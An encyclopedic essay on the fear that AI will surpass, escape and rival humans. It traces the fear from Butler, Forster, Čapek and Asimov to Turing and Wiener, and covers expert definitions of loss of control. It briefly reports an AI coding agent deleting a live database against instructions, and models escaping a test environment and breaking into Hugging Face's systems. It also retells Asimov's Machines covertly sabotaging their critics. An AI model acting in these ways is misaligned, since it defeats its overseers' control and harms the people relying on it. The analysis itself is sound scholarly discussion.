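# The fear that artificial intelligence will surpass and escape human understanding: its origins in science fiction and its place in expert debate

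## What the fear claims

The fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will outgrow its makers is older than the computer. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote of machines as our successors in 1863, the mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the worry to real computers around 1960, and by 2026 it had spread to newspaper columns, draft laws and the social media posts of people who have worked at AI companies. People usually state it as one idea, that machines will become too clever for us to understand and will then take over. The full fear combines four claims: that machines will surpass people, that people will cease to understand them, that people will lose control of them, and that the machines will form a new species that rivals our own.

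In September 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a group that writes scenarios of AI development, made all four claims in a short post. CBS News, in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, quoted him as saying that the companies cannot control the AIs they have today, that future ones will be "much smarter and harder to understand", and that even success would leave the world with "a new artificial species of superintelligences". In that last case the superintelligences would obey a handful of people, and their obedience is what alarms him. His claim about a new species therefore does not depend on his claim about control.

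### Four claims that can come apart

One claim can be true while the other three are false. A pocket calculator surpasses every living person at long division, but engineers know exactly how it works, anyone can switch it off, and it does not reproduce.

Paracetamol is an example of something people use but don't fully understand. Pharmacologists still argue about how it relieves pain, but the drug has no intelligence, and a patient who dislikes the effect can stop taking it.

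*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares how various industries use the phrase "loss of control". In the car industry, it can mean that a car turns away from the path its driver intended, as when it skids on ice. A car can be out of control in this sense even though the physics of skidding is well understood and the car is not intelligent.

Mice in a kitchen are a rival species. They multiply, vary, and compete with the people in the house for food. But the people are still smarter than the mice, know roughly what they will do, and have traps to catch them.

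People who hold all four claims usually reason that cleverer machines are harder to understand, that we cannot correct what we cannot understand, and that machines we cannot correct will end up pursuing their own interests. Each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next. If a program outperformed every mathematician, that alone would not show whether its off switch worked. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 talk in which the mathematician Alan Turing considered machines that surpass people but remain under their control. He suggested that people might keep the machines "in a subservient position" by cutting the power at strategic moments, and would still feel humbled by them.

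None of the four requires a conscious machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment involving more than 100 experts, lists the abilities an AI system might need to escape control. It defines each ability by the system's outputs and their effects, and makes no assumption about whether the system experiences anything.

### Surpassing people

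A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The mathematician I. J. Good had written about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965.

The most important words in the definition are "nearly every". Computers have long outperformed people in narrow fields from arithmetic to chess, as Wilks points out, so if the definition required superiority in only one field, a calculator would meet it. IEEE's *hyper intelligence*, a reference entry from the engineers' association, gives the same reason for the words "virtually all domains". The definition also needs "nearly" because no amount of intelligence can improve on perfect play in some games. Two competent players of noughts and crosses, for example, always draw.

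Definitions also differ on whom the machine has to beat. Bostrom, as quoted by Wilks, compares it with "the best current human minds". A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, describes a system that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News. The physicist Max Tegmark gave the same outlet a far more demanding example, a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together, though he meant it as a case that would certainly count, not as the minimum. A machine could beat the best chemist at chemistry and the best lawyer at law and still know less than the world's chemists and lawyers combined. Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive therefore mean little unless forecasters say which definition they are using.

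Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence thinks as people do but much faster, a *collective* one consists of many minds working together, and a *quality* one thinks better. He held that any of these could in time develop the technology for the others. Wilks, who spent his career in AI research, found the emphasis on speed odd. He argued that nobody calls a calculator intelligent because it is fast, and that a superfast diplomat would probably not be very successful. He also argued that faster processors had never improved AI on their own, and credited its progress to better algorithms and larger machines.

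Wilks's first point still seems right, but his second has become harder to defend in a strong form. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), recounts an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes AI's recent leaps mainly to more computing resources. This does not refute Wilks, who had allowed for larger machines, but the quality of results now seems more closely tied to the amount of computing than it did in 2019.

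### Beyond understanding

"We will not understand them" can mean at least four things.

One version of the fear is that AI will act too fast for people to follow in time. A stock-trading program, for example, buys and sells within a fraction of a second. Its rule may be simple, and an analyst can read the log the next morning and understand every trade, but by then the money is gone.

*Too opaque to read.* A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it behaves predictably, but the program that recognises the face is typically a neural network, a huge collection of numbers that a training process adjusts until the right answers come out. Nobody can look at those numbers and see why a particular face matched. Such a system is called *opaque* because people can observe its outputs but cannot read its inner steps as reasons. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, are opaque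 for the same reason. Pachocki, as reported by 观察者网, describes modern AI as grown more than designed. Engineers choose the structure and supply the data, and the patterns that produce its outputs form during training. The article compares the result to the brain, whose cells and chemistry neuroscientists can measure without being able to explain how an idea arises. Its conclusion that people can only watch from outside and guess goes too far, since Bengio and colleagues count interpretability, research that tries to explain a trained network by examining its internal workings, among the methods now in development.

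*Impossible to predict.* A system can be hard to predict even when its workings are known. Forecasters know the physics of the atmosphere and can read every line of their own models, but they cannot say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon two months from now. The mild version of the claim about AI, made by Bengio and colleagues, is that training is complex and developers cannot fully predict what behaviours a model will exhibit. Anyone can still predict a good deal about a chatbot, for instance that it will answer an English question in English. The strong version says that no one could ever predict such a system, even in principle, and no list of surprises from existing models can establish that.

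*Built on concepts no human could grasp.* The fear is that we will be to some machine as a dog is to us. A dog that travels to work with its owner learns the platform and perhaps the hour, but it will never have the idea of a timetable, even with more time or a more patient owner. This is the most dramatic of the four meanings and the hardest to support with an example, because any concept a person can explain in writing is one a person can grasp. Wilks makes a related point against Bostrom, who had named protein folding and a fleet of space probes as work for a superintelligence. Wilks writes that possibly no one fully understands both fields, and asks how Bostrom could then know that the problems plainly require a superintelligence.

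It matters which meaning an author has in mind, because the remedies differ. A forced delay deals with speed, and better instruments might deal with opacity, but neither helps much with a system that is unpredictable in the way the weather is. For such a system, the sensible course is to limit the damage it can do. If the system uses concepts beyond us, the best available help may be a rough translation whose accuracy we could not check.

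Even so, authors often move from one of these claims to another. Wiener worried largely about speed, while the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who popularised the term "Singularity", wrote about a future that people could not foresee. Rafizadeh's *AI*, a newspaper opinion piece of September 2026, covers most of the claims in a few paragraphs. He begins with a program that keeps writing better versions of itself, leading to a growth in intelligence that humans "will find difficult to follow or understand". Next he asks whether people can "reliably determine" what a system more capable than its creators will do, which is a question about prediction. Later he warns that AI may improve faster than people can "understand, evaluate and control it". A slower release schedule would ease this last worry, which concerns the time between models, but it would leave each model as opaque as before.

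### Out of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrict or stop an AI system. Official definitions agree on this but differ in their details, so whether it has already happened depends on the definition.

In their safety report, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for such models requires only that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not they can regain it. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's entire live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the European definition, because nobody was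 reliably directing the system, but not under the safety report's, because people regained control easily. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a still broader definition, which includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction" and so covers many ordinary software faults.

The definitions also differ on how intelligent the machine must be, which bears directly on the four claims. Some that Stix and colleagues collected tie loss of control to machines more intelligent than people, or specifically to superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". His wording seems better, since a driver can lose control of a skidding car, which has no intelligence. Bengio and colleagues likewise name three conditions for a severe case: the system has abilities that could undermine human control, it tends to use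 them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. These conditions include neither general superiority to humans nor opacity, although opacity would make a harmful tendency harder to spot.

Stix and colleagues treat loss of control as a matter of degree, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt. *Deviation* covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, like the wiped database. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and can be contained only through a difficult and perhaps very expensive effort. *Strict* loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the standard example. This is probably the most useful of the schemes, because someone can accept that the mildest degree occurs today without taking a position on the worst.

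All of these are active cases, in which the system's own behaviour prevents the people in charge from controlling it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish them from *passive* loss of control, where people gradually lose control by handing over too many decisions. A driver who can no longer find the way across town after ten years of following satellite navigation has lost some control in a similar way, without any resistance from the device.

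### A rival species

Calling machines a species borrows a term from biology, and machines would have to meet certain conditions for it to apply. Members of a species reproduce, and their offspring inherit traits and vary. Members also compete, and some variants leave more descendants than others.

Software reproduces in the sense that anyone can copy it exactly and almost for free. Some programs also copy themselves, as computer worms have done since the 1980s with no real intelligence. In AI systems, the ability to create or maintain copies or variants of oneself is called autonomous replication and adaptation. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that models could not yet do this reliably. The models failed at steps such as the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, although in one laboratory study a model did copy to new servers what researchers had presented to it as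 its own code. The test scores published with that judgement come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, so the judgement may already be out of date, or may soon be. Rafizadeh recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Escape is different from reproduction, but an escaped program has more opportunities to copy itself.

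Variation and inheritance are literal too. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies the standard conditions for natural selection to AI agents, meaning systems that act on their own towards a goal. Agents differ in their algorithms, data and computing power. New ones build on earlier versions and learn from other AIs. Agents that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves are more likely to replace humans and other AIs. Animals vary as they reproduce, though, while a copy of software is identical to the original, and engineers deliberately make most of the changes between versions.

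The same paper finds that car designs and legal systems also meet the conditions. Car designs vary, manufacturers carry features forward, and reliable models sell more. Nobody fears cars as a rival species, so natural selection alone cannot explain why the idea is frightening. The paper notes that car designs are not agents, political parties cannot exist without humans, and many evolved things hardly compete with us. These remarks suggest that a rival species would have to act as an agent, exist without humans and compete with us. AI agents act in at least a limited way and compete with people for some kinds of work, but they depend on people to build the chips, run the power stations and pay for both. AI systems also still compete with each other largely for customers, who can favour obedient products.

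The idea of AI as a new species is in tension with Bostrom's superintelligence, which many people picture when they hear the word "species". Bostrom expects a *singleton*, one machine that gains the upper hand and keeps it. Wilks objects that such a machine would presumably have to give up making others, in case they turned on it, and so would end its own evolution. He adds that permanently fixed goals, which Bostrom also expects, would be close to a death sentence for any living thing. A single machine with no offspring and no variation is not a species in the biologist's sense, so someone who fears both a singleton and a new species fears two different futures.

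Legal personality is a separate question, though the two often meet in debates about what a machine is. It is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which allows its holder to own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. People and companies both have it. A limited company with one director and no staff is a legal person, although it is no more intelligent than its director and belongs to no species. A legislature could in principle give the same status to a simple program, or refuse it to a superintelligence.

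## Machines as successors in fiction, 1863 to 1950

Stories about artificial beings that escape their makers are much older than stories about machines cleverer than people. In the Jewish legend best known from Prague, a rabbi uses sacred words to bring a clay figure, the golem, to life, and in some versions it runs wild until he takes the words away. The golem is strong but usually cannot speak. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) comes closer to the modern fear. Its creature learns to talk by eavesdropping on a family, and Victor Frankenstein destroys the mate he is making for the creature because he fears they will breed and create a rival species. But the creature explains his grievances at length, and Frankenstein understands him. Neither story has a being too intelligent for its maker to understand.

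### Butler's letter of 1863

Samuel Butler was a twenty-seven-year-old Cambridge graduate who ran a sheep station in New Zealand and had read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out. Other readers of Darwin were already comparing machines with animals. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, quotes the American botanist Asa Gray, who wrote in 1860 that if boats could breed, they would pass on their improvements as cattle do. Gray made the comparison to explain Darwin's theory, whereas Butler asked what the theory meant for machines.

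Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863, as a letter signed "Cellarius". It began by contrasting the rapid progress of machines, from the lever to the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, with the slow progress of animals and plants. Butler proposed treating machines as a new kingdom of life, following the mineral, vegetable and animal kingdoms.

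Butler next gave human use the role of natural selection, since people keep the machines that serve them. He then looked for signs of descent, as a naturalist would. The watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. His own tobacco pipe had a useless knob under the bowl. On older pipes the knob had been broad and flat, so that a smoker could rest the pipe on a table without marking the wood. He compared it to the rudimentary organs of animals, which have also lost their function.

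Butler wrote that people were daily giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would be to them what intellect has been to us. A reader in 1863 might have thought of the governor, which slows a steam engine when it runs too fast. Butler predicted that we would in time become the inferior race, in self-control as well as in power, since machines have no greed or jealousy. We would live with them as horses and dogs live with us, and live rather well, because they would need us to build, feed and mend them. He admitted that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without us, and he pointed out that they already helped to make one another.

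Meanwhile more people every day were spending their lives tending machines. Butler concluded that the machines would certainly rule one day, and he called for every one of them to be destroyed immediately. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he argued, the objection itself proved "that our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

That last step does not follow, because people can depend on something without being ruled by it. They cannot give up wheat, but wheat does not govern them. Butler arranged his own working life around sheep, which farmers had bred to be useful, and the sheep did not rule him either. But he did see why it is little comfort that customers prefer obedient products. A town cannot switch off a water pump it relies on, even if the pump is perfectly obedient. Butler's machines gain their hold on people in the same way, by being obedient and useful, without any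 rebellion.

Butler's letter contains every part of the fear except the idea that people would be unable to understand the machines' thoughts. He compared people to dogs only to describe how the machines would treat us.

### "The Book of the Machines"

Butler expanded the letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the novel, a traveller reaches a country that has abolished most of its machinery, and he translates the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do it.

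The treatise takes up consciousness, which the letter had barely touched. It argues that the lack of consciousness in existing machines is poor evidence about later ones, since an observer of the earth before life began would have seen no reason to expect minds. The argument is fair but limited, because it would apply equally well to rocks and anything else that lacks consciousness.

The treatise also has a better answer to the objection that machines do not breed. It argues, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* explains, that clover cannot reproduce without bees and most ants in a colony never reproduce, yet we call both alive. A complicated machine is more like "a city or society" than a single animal, and other machines have made most of its parts. On this view, it hardly matters that people still have to help machines reproduce. The comparison with bees is limited, though, because people, unlike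 bees, could in principle agree to stop building a machine.

The relationship between machines and people is also worse than in the letter. The machines now live on people like parasites, having "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". The treatise predicts no revolt or sudden shock, but a change so gradual that people will never reach a moment when resistance seems called for.

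A second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are extra limbs, which people carry outside their bodies and can put down. When a man digs, the spade lengthens his forearm and his hand becomes a joint. On this view, a machine can no more overthrow its owner than an arm can. The argument works well for spades but less well for devices that keep acting when nobody is holding them, which were the treatise's subject. This defender of machines also worries that they will "so equalise men's powers" that weaker people survive and the human body becomes "purely rudimentary".

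The Erewhonians side with the first writer and destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. They choose that figure after a long dispute over a mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, which they finally judge dangerous. The dispute is comic, but it accurately shows the difficulty a legislature faces when it wants to ban dangerous machines and has to say which ones it means.

### Whether Butler was joking

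Critics have long treated *Erewhon* as satire, and *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy* (Allen, 2023) reports that it is widely rated among the best in English. The best evidence that the machine chapters were a joke comes from Butler himself, who wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872 to apologise because some reviewers had taken them for an attack on him. Butler called the theory "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". His real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Bishop Joseph Butler, and he wanted to show how easily a clever analogy can make nonsense plausible. On 30 May he told Darwin that his new preface would make clear that he had "intended no villainy by the machines". That preface describes the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy".

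Butler had also answered his own letter. In "Lucubratio Ebria" (*The Press*, July 1865; reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, 1914), he posed as a different correspondent and called it a "mistake" to treat machines as creatures and expect them to triumph. The limb theory in *Erewhon* grew out of this view. The article's narrator claims to be writing under the influence of hot whisky, but in a letter that seems to be about this article, Butler told a friend he had written it with deliberation and "upon tea, not upon whiskey".

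In *Unconscious Memory* (1880), however, Butler recalled starting from a real question, whether living things are simply very complicated machines. If they are, a machine that became complicated enough would be alive. He said there had been "plenty of amusement" in the idea and that he had believed more in the limb theory, but he presented the first letter as a stage in serious thinking. By 1880 he held that the line between living and lifeless matter was arbitrary.

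Neither account is entirely reliable. In 1872 Butler was writing to a man he admired and feared he had insulted, so he had reason to stress the fun. In 1880 he admitted that he could not remember exactly what his position had been in 1863. He also placed his second letter within weeks of the first, although "Lucubratio Ebria", if that is the one he meant, appeared two years later. According to *darwin among the machines*, an online commentary on the letter, the historian Lewis Mumford thought that only the call to destroy the machines should be read with some skepticism. Butler was probably serious about the premise, that nothing absolute separates a living thing from a mechanism, but not about the prediction. Later readers did not always distinguish the two, and both Turing and Wiener invoked him in earnest.

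Two of Butler's contemporaries took the idea further. Around 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall described to a Cambridge discussion club a machine that could learn. When two of its wheels often turned together, a band between them tightened, until one wheel could set the other going. The machine could also build copies of itself with small accidental differences, on which natural selection would act. Marshall's paper was not published until 1994, so it can hardly have influenced anyone outside his circle. George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879) reached far more readers. Her narrator imagines machines that repair and reproduce themselves, put first the unskilled and then the learned out of work, and finally fill the planet without being conscious of anything. Butler thought she had copied him, though *Babbage Meets Darwin* says it is quite possible that she developed the idea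 independently.

### A machine nobody understands

E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) added the idea that people could lose their understanding of the machines they depend on. Its characters live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, air and conversation. They have forgotten that human beings built it, and they treat it with religious awe. Each attendant knows only his own small part of the work, and the last people who understood the whole Machine died long ago.

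This Machine has no intelligence and no wishes. People do not understand it because they have divided the knowledge too finely and no longer want to know. When they hear odd noises in the music, they complain to a committee, then get used to the noises. The apparatus that does the repairs is also breaking down, and nobody can fix it. Eventually everything stops and the people underground die.

Forster's characters lose control passively, by handing over too much to the machine. They die because they have lost the habit of checking as well as their knowledge of how the machine works. Ignorance of the whole machine alone would not have been enough to kill them. Nobody alive could build a passenger jet alone, yet airlines fly them safely because the people who know the engines can talk to the people who know the wings, and all of them can look things up.

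### Workers who replace their makers

Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920, gave English the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour, and the European Parliament cited it nearly a century later in a resolution on robotics. Čapek's Robots are human-looking workers made of artificial flesh in a factory. They are not superintelligent; the factory's manager explains that they have astonishing memories but never think of anything new. They defeat humanity because their owners have built enormous numbers of them and governments have armed them.

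In *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the Robots spare one man, a builder called Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do. They then find that they cannot make more Robots, because the only copy of the formula has burned. Their machines turn out "nothing but bloody chunks of meat", a line quoted in an essay on the play. The Robots beg and threaten Alquist for the secret, but he does not have it. In the closing scene a male and a female Robot fall in love, and Alquist sends them off as a new Adam and Eve.

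Čapek's plot has a rival species and a loss of control, but no superior intelligence. It also depends on the weakness Butler had noticed in 1863, that the machines need their makers in order to reproduce. The lost formula differs from the fragmented knowledge in Forster's story because it was never beyond human understanding. One person discovered it and wrote it down, and another could have read it.

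John W. Campbell, who later edited the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, imagined machines succeeding humanity without rebelling. In "The Last Evolution" (1932), people live at leisure alongside loyal thinking machines. Invaders from another star wipe out humanity, and the machines design a successor made of pure energy, which defeats the invaders. The narrator is a machine, the last of a type that has itself become obsolete. Campbell's more lasting contribution was the idea that people build a thinking machine, which then builds something better than itself. Mathematicians turned that idea into a formal argument thirty years later.

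### Servants that cannot disobey

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), humanoid machines follow their inventor's one rule exactly, which is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take away power tools and sports, then most other things that might hurt someone. They treat unhappy people with drugs or brain surgery. The inventor had expected others to misuse the machines for war, so he made the rule impossible for anyone to change, including himself. He tries to destroy the central brain that runs them and fails. The main character is left sitting with nothing he is allowed to do.

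Williamson's story is useful because it separates control from understanding. Everyone in it understands the humanoids, which announce their purpose and act on it, but that understanding doesn't help people control them. The story also shows a problem with making a rule impossible to change, which is that protecting it from bad people also prevents a good person from correcting a mistake in it.

Isaac Asimov had already spent several years writing stories about rules for robots. He disliked the plot in which the creature destroys its maker, and thought that engineers would build in safeguards as they do with any dangerous tool. His Three Laws, which he first set out in full in "Runaround" (1942), work as a ranking:

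1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the First or Second.

In most of the stories, the Laws produce results their designers did not expect. In "Runaround" an engineer on Mercury casually orders an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a pool that is dangerous to it. The order is weak, and the manufacturer has strengthened this model's instinct for self-protection. The two pressures balance at a certain distance from the pool, so the robot keeps circling it. The engineers did not foresee this, but they work out the cause afterwards, and one of them breaks the deadlock by risking his own life, which brings in the First Law.

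In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines bound by the First Law plan the economies of the world's four regions, and they have ended war and unemployment. Then small errors appear, such as a steelworks producing too much and a canal falling behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, cannot check the calculations. Mathematicians had designed a machine to help design a more complicated one, which helped design the next, and the present Machines are ten such steps away from anything a person worked out. When Byerley asks one of them about the errors, it answers only that the matter admits of no explanation.

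Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, concludes that the errors are deliberate. A movement hostile to the Machines has members in important posts, and the Machines are arranging small failures so that these people lose their jobs. The Machines now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole, and humanity would suffer if someone destroyed them. Byerley objects that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because people were always at the mercy of economic forces they did not understand. She adds that at least the Machines now understand those forces.

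Her reply has force, because a farmer ruined by a distant banking crisis in 1930 had no more control over events than Byerley has, and could not take comfort in knowing that someone else did. But while Asimov, as the author, could decide that the Machines were benevolent, she has no way to test it. She trusts them because she trusts the First Law, which has been passed down through ten rounds of design that nobody could check. She can observe only that the world is prosperous and that a few officials have lost their posts, and she would observe the same thing, at least for a while, if the Machines were protecting themselves for their own sake.

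### The claims in place by 1950

All four claims were in print before artificial intelligence became a research field, which got its name in the mid-1950s. Butler described machines that surpass people, rule them and form their own species. Forster added a system that people no longer understand. Asimov combined superior ability with the loss of understanding and control, though his four Machines are hardly a species. None of these works plainly makes all four claims.

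The stories also gave different reasons why people might not understand a machine. Forster blamed specialisation, Čapek a burnt manuscript, and Asimov a series of designs, each more complicated than the last. Only Asimov's reason depends on the machine's superior intelligence. None of the stories describes a machine that is opaque in the way modern neural networks are. Marshall's learning machine came closest, but anyone could have inspected its wheels and bands.

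## Computer scientists take up the idea, 1951 to 1965

### Turing on the radio

In 1951 Alan Turing, then working on an early computer at the University of Manchester, brought Butler's prediction from fiction into computing in two radio talks. The BBC broadcast the first, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, on 15 May, in a series of lectures by Britain's computer pioneers. In it, he mainly wanted to show that it is not unreasonable to call a digital computer a brain. Only his script remains, because no recording of his voice survives, according to The Aperiodical's *I've re-recorded Alan Turing's "Can Computers Think?" radio broadcasts* (2018).

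Turing went on to ask where people would stand if a machine thought more intelligently than they did. He compared this prospect to being overtaken by the pig or the rat. Hardly anyone would deny that this could happen in theory, he said, but people had stopped worrying about it because they had lived with both animals for so long without either getting much cleverer. He considered the machine a closer danger, one that would almost certainly come within a thousand years if it came at all. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

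He gave the second talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on a discussion programme made in Manchester. This time he assumed that intelligent machines were possible and asked what would follow. He expected intellectuals to oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they would probably be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". He also thought the machines would soon surpass humans, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Turing concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way Butler describes in *Erewhon*.

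In the second talk, Turing linked two of the claims that make up the fear. He said people would struggle to understand the machines because the machines would be cleverer, although he seems to have thought that hard work would let people keep up for a while. He also expected the machines to take control, but he cited a novel instead of giving an argument. Greater intelligence doesn't by itself bring control, since a pupil can become cleverer than her teacher without taking over the school.

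Readers disagree about how serious Turing was. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* describes his attitude as gentle mockery with a serious edge, and the philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called this side of the talks "comic-strip stuff". The tone is playful, and Turing was not sounding an alarm, since he allowed a thousand years for the danger to arrive. But he had already defended the possibility of thinking machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), published in a philosophy journal, and I see no sign that he was joking about that.

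### Understanding that comes too late

Turing's remedy of cutting the power at strategic moments works only if someone can recognise those moments. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), doubted that people always could. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960) entirely rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People had dismissed Butler because they took this belief to mean that a machine must always remain subject to its makers. Wiener added that the machines of Butler's day had been much less hazardous because they supplied only power, whereas the new ones did some thinking and communicating.

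In his main argument, he conceded that people can perhaps comprehend the workings of any machine they make "sooner or later". But this may take them longer than the machine takes to act, possibly by years or even generations, and criticism is useless once the damage is done. He gave the example of a driver who sees the danger but reacts too slowly to keep the car from hitting a wall. A machine could therefore be dangerous because it is faster than the people in charge of it, even if it is no more intelligent.

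Wiener also explained why an off switch might not be enough. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, people can have a working off switch but lack the information they need to know when to use it.

For example, suppose a program sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks, and the water takes six hours to reach the first tap. One engineer checks the program's decisions and can reverse any dose once she understands that it is wrong.

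| Invented case | Program decides every | Engineer needs, per decision | Time until harm | What she can check in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow program | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 6 hours | Every decision |
| Fast program | 1 minute | 30 minutes | 6 hours | One decision in 30 |
| Fast program that is harder to understand | 1 minute | 10 hours | 6 hours | None |

If the program makes a decision every *d* minutes and she needs *u* minutes to understand one, with *u* greater than *d*, she can check at most *d*/*u* of the decisions. Her checks help only if *u* is shorter than the time until harm. In the second case, the waterworks could hire thirty engineers. In the third, extra engineers would help only if they could divide the work on a single decision.

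But the waterworks could also install a meter that closes a valve when the chlorine in the pipe gets too high. That would protect the town in all three cases without anyone having to understand the reasons for the program's output. Wiener's argument is therefore strongest where nobody has thought to measure the harm, or where the first measurable sign comes too late to help.

### The checkers program

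Wiener's evidence came from programs that played checkers. The simplest kind gives fixed weights to things like the number of pieces and their mobility, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically reviews past games, works out which weights would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones, and uses them in later play. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker.

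The word "completely" is too strong. The programmer could not foresee the moves, but he could still switch off the computer. He could also catch up. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published by U.S. News & World Report in February 1964, Wiener said that the machine had systematically beaten its inventor "until he learned a little more about checkers". The programs were also clumsy in the endgame, because they kept the same strategy when the board was nearly empty. The evidence shows that a program can surprise its author and surpass him at a task, but not that understanding comes too late, since in this case it came soon enough and only a game was at stake.

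Wiener thought the human brain was far better than machines at the higher areas of logic. He expected it to keep its lead at some level for a long time, although that level might keep rising.

### The wrong purpose

Speed would matter less if machines always pursued what their owners wanted. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have avoided this by counting the bottles in his warehouse. He knows what the program is for, but he chose the wrong goal and found out late.

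Wiener's more serious example was nuclear war. He thought it quite possible that the armed forces would use learning machines to program the decision to launch. A machine could not learn this from real wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, so its decisions would depend on how the designers of those games had defined victory. If their definition did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win "on points" and sacrifice the nation. Under a hypothetical scoring rule that awarded ten points for destroying an enemy base and deducted one for each of the country's own cities lost, a program that maximised its score would give up as many as nine cities to destroy one base.

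Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for the death of his son. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". In the 1964 interview he suggested that military computers could be used more safely to work out what would happen if someone pushed the button in different circumstances, and especially when not to push it.

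Wiener's argument about slavery is less convincing. He wrote that we want a slave to be intelligent, so that he can help us, and also subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He pointed to clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. But a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him, and he probably wanted to be free. Wiener did not show that a machine would have any such wish.

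A better version of the argument does not need one. An assistant who follows every instruction to the letter will behave like the bottle factory, but one who uses judgement will sometimes depart from the instructions and make the decision for us. The more we rely on that judgement, the less we are in charge. This tension is real, although employers live with it every day and dismiss assistants whose judgement is bad.

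### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He said that nothing comes out of it that has not been put in, apart from an occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are those of its programmer, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

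Samuel was right in the sense that the program's new weights followed from his rules and the record of play. But in that sense everything a child learns has also been "put in", by genes, parents, teachers and the world. Wiener was denying a different claim, that what a machine does must stay within what its programmer knows and can control. Samuel's own program is good evidence for Wiener. Samuel supplied a list of factors and a method for adjusting their weights, but he did not supply the weights that beat him, and he could not have, because they produced a better game than he knew how to play.

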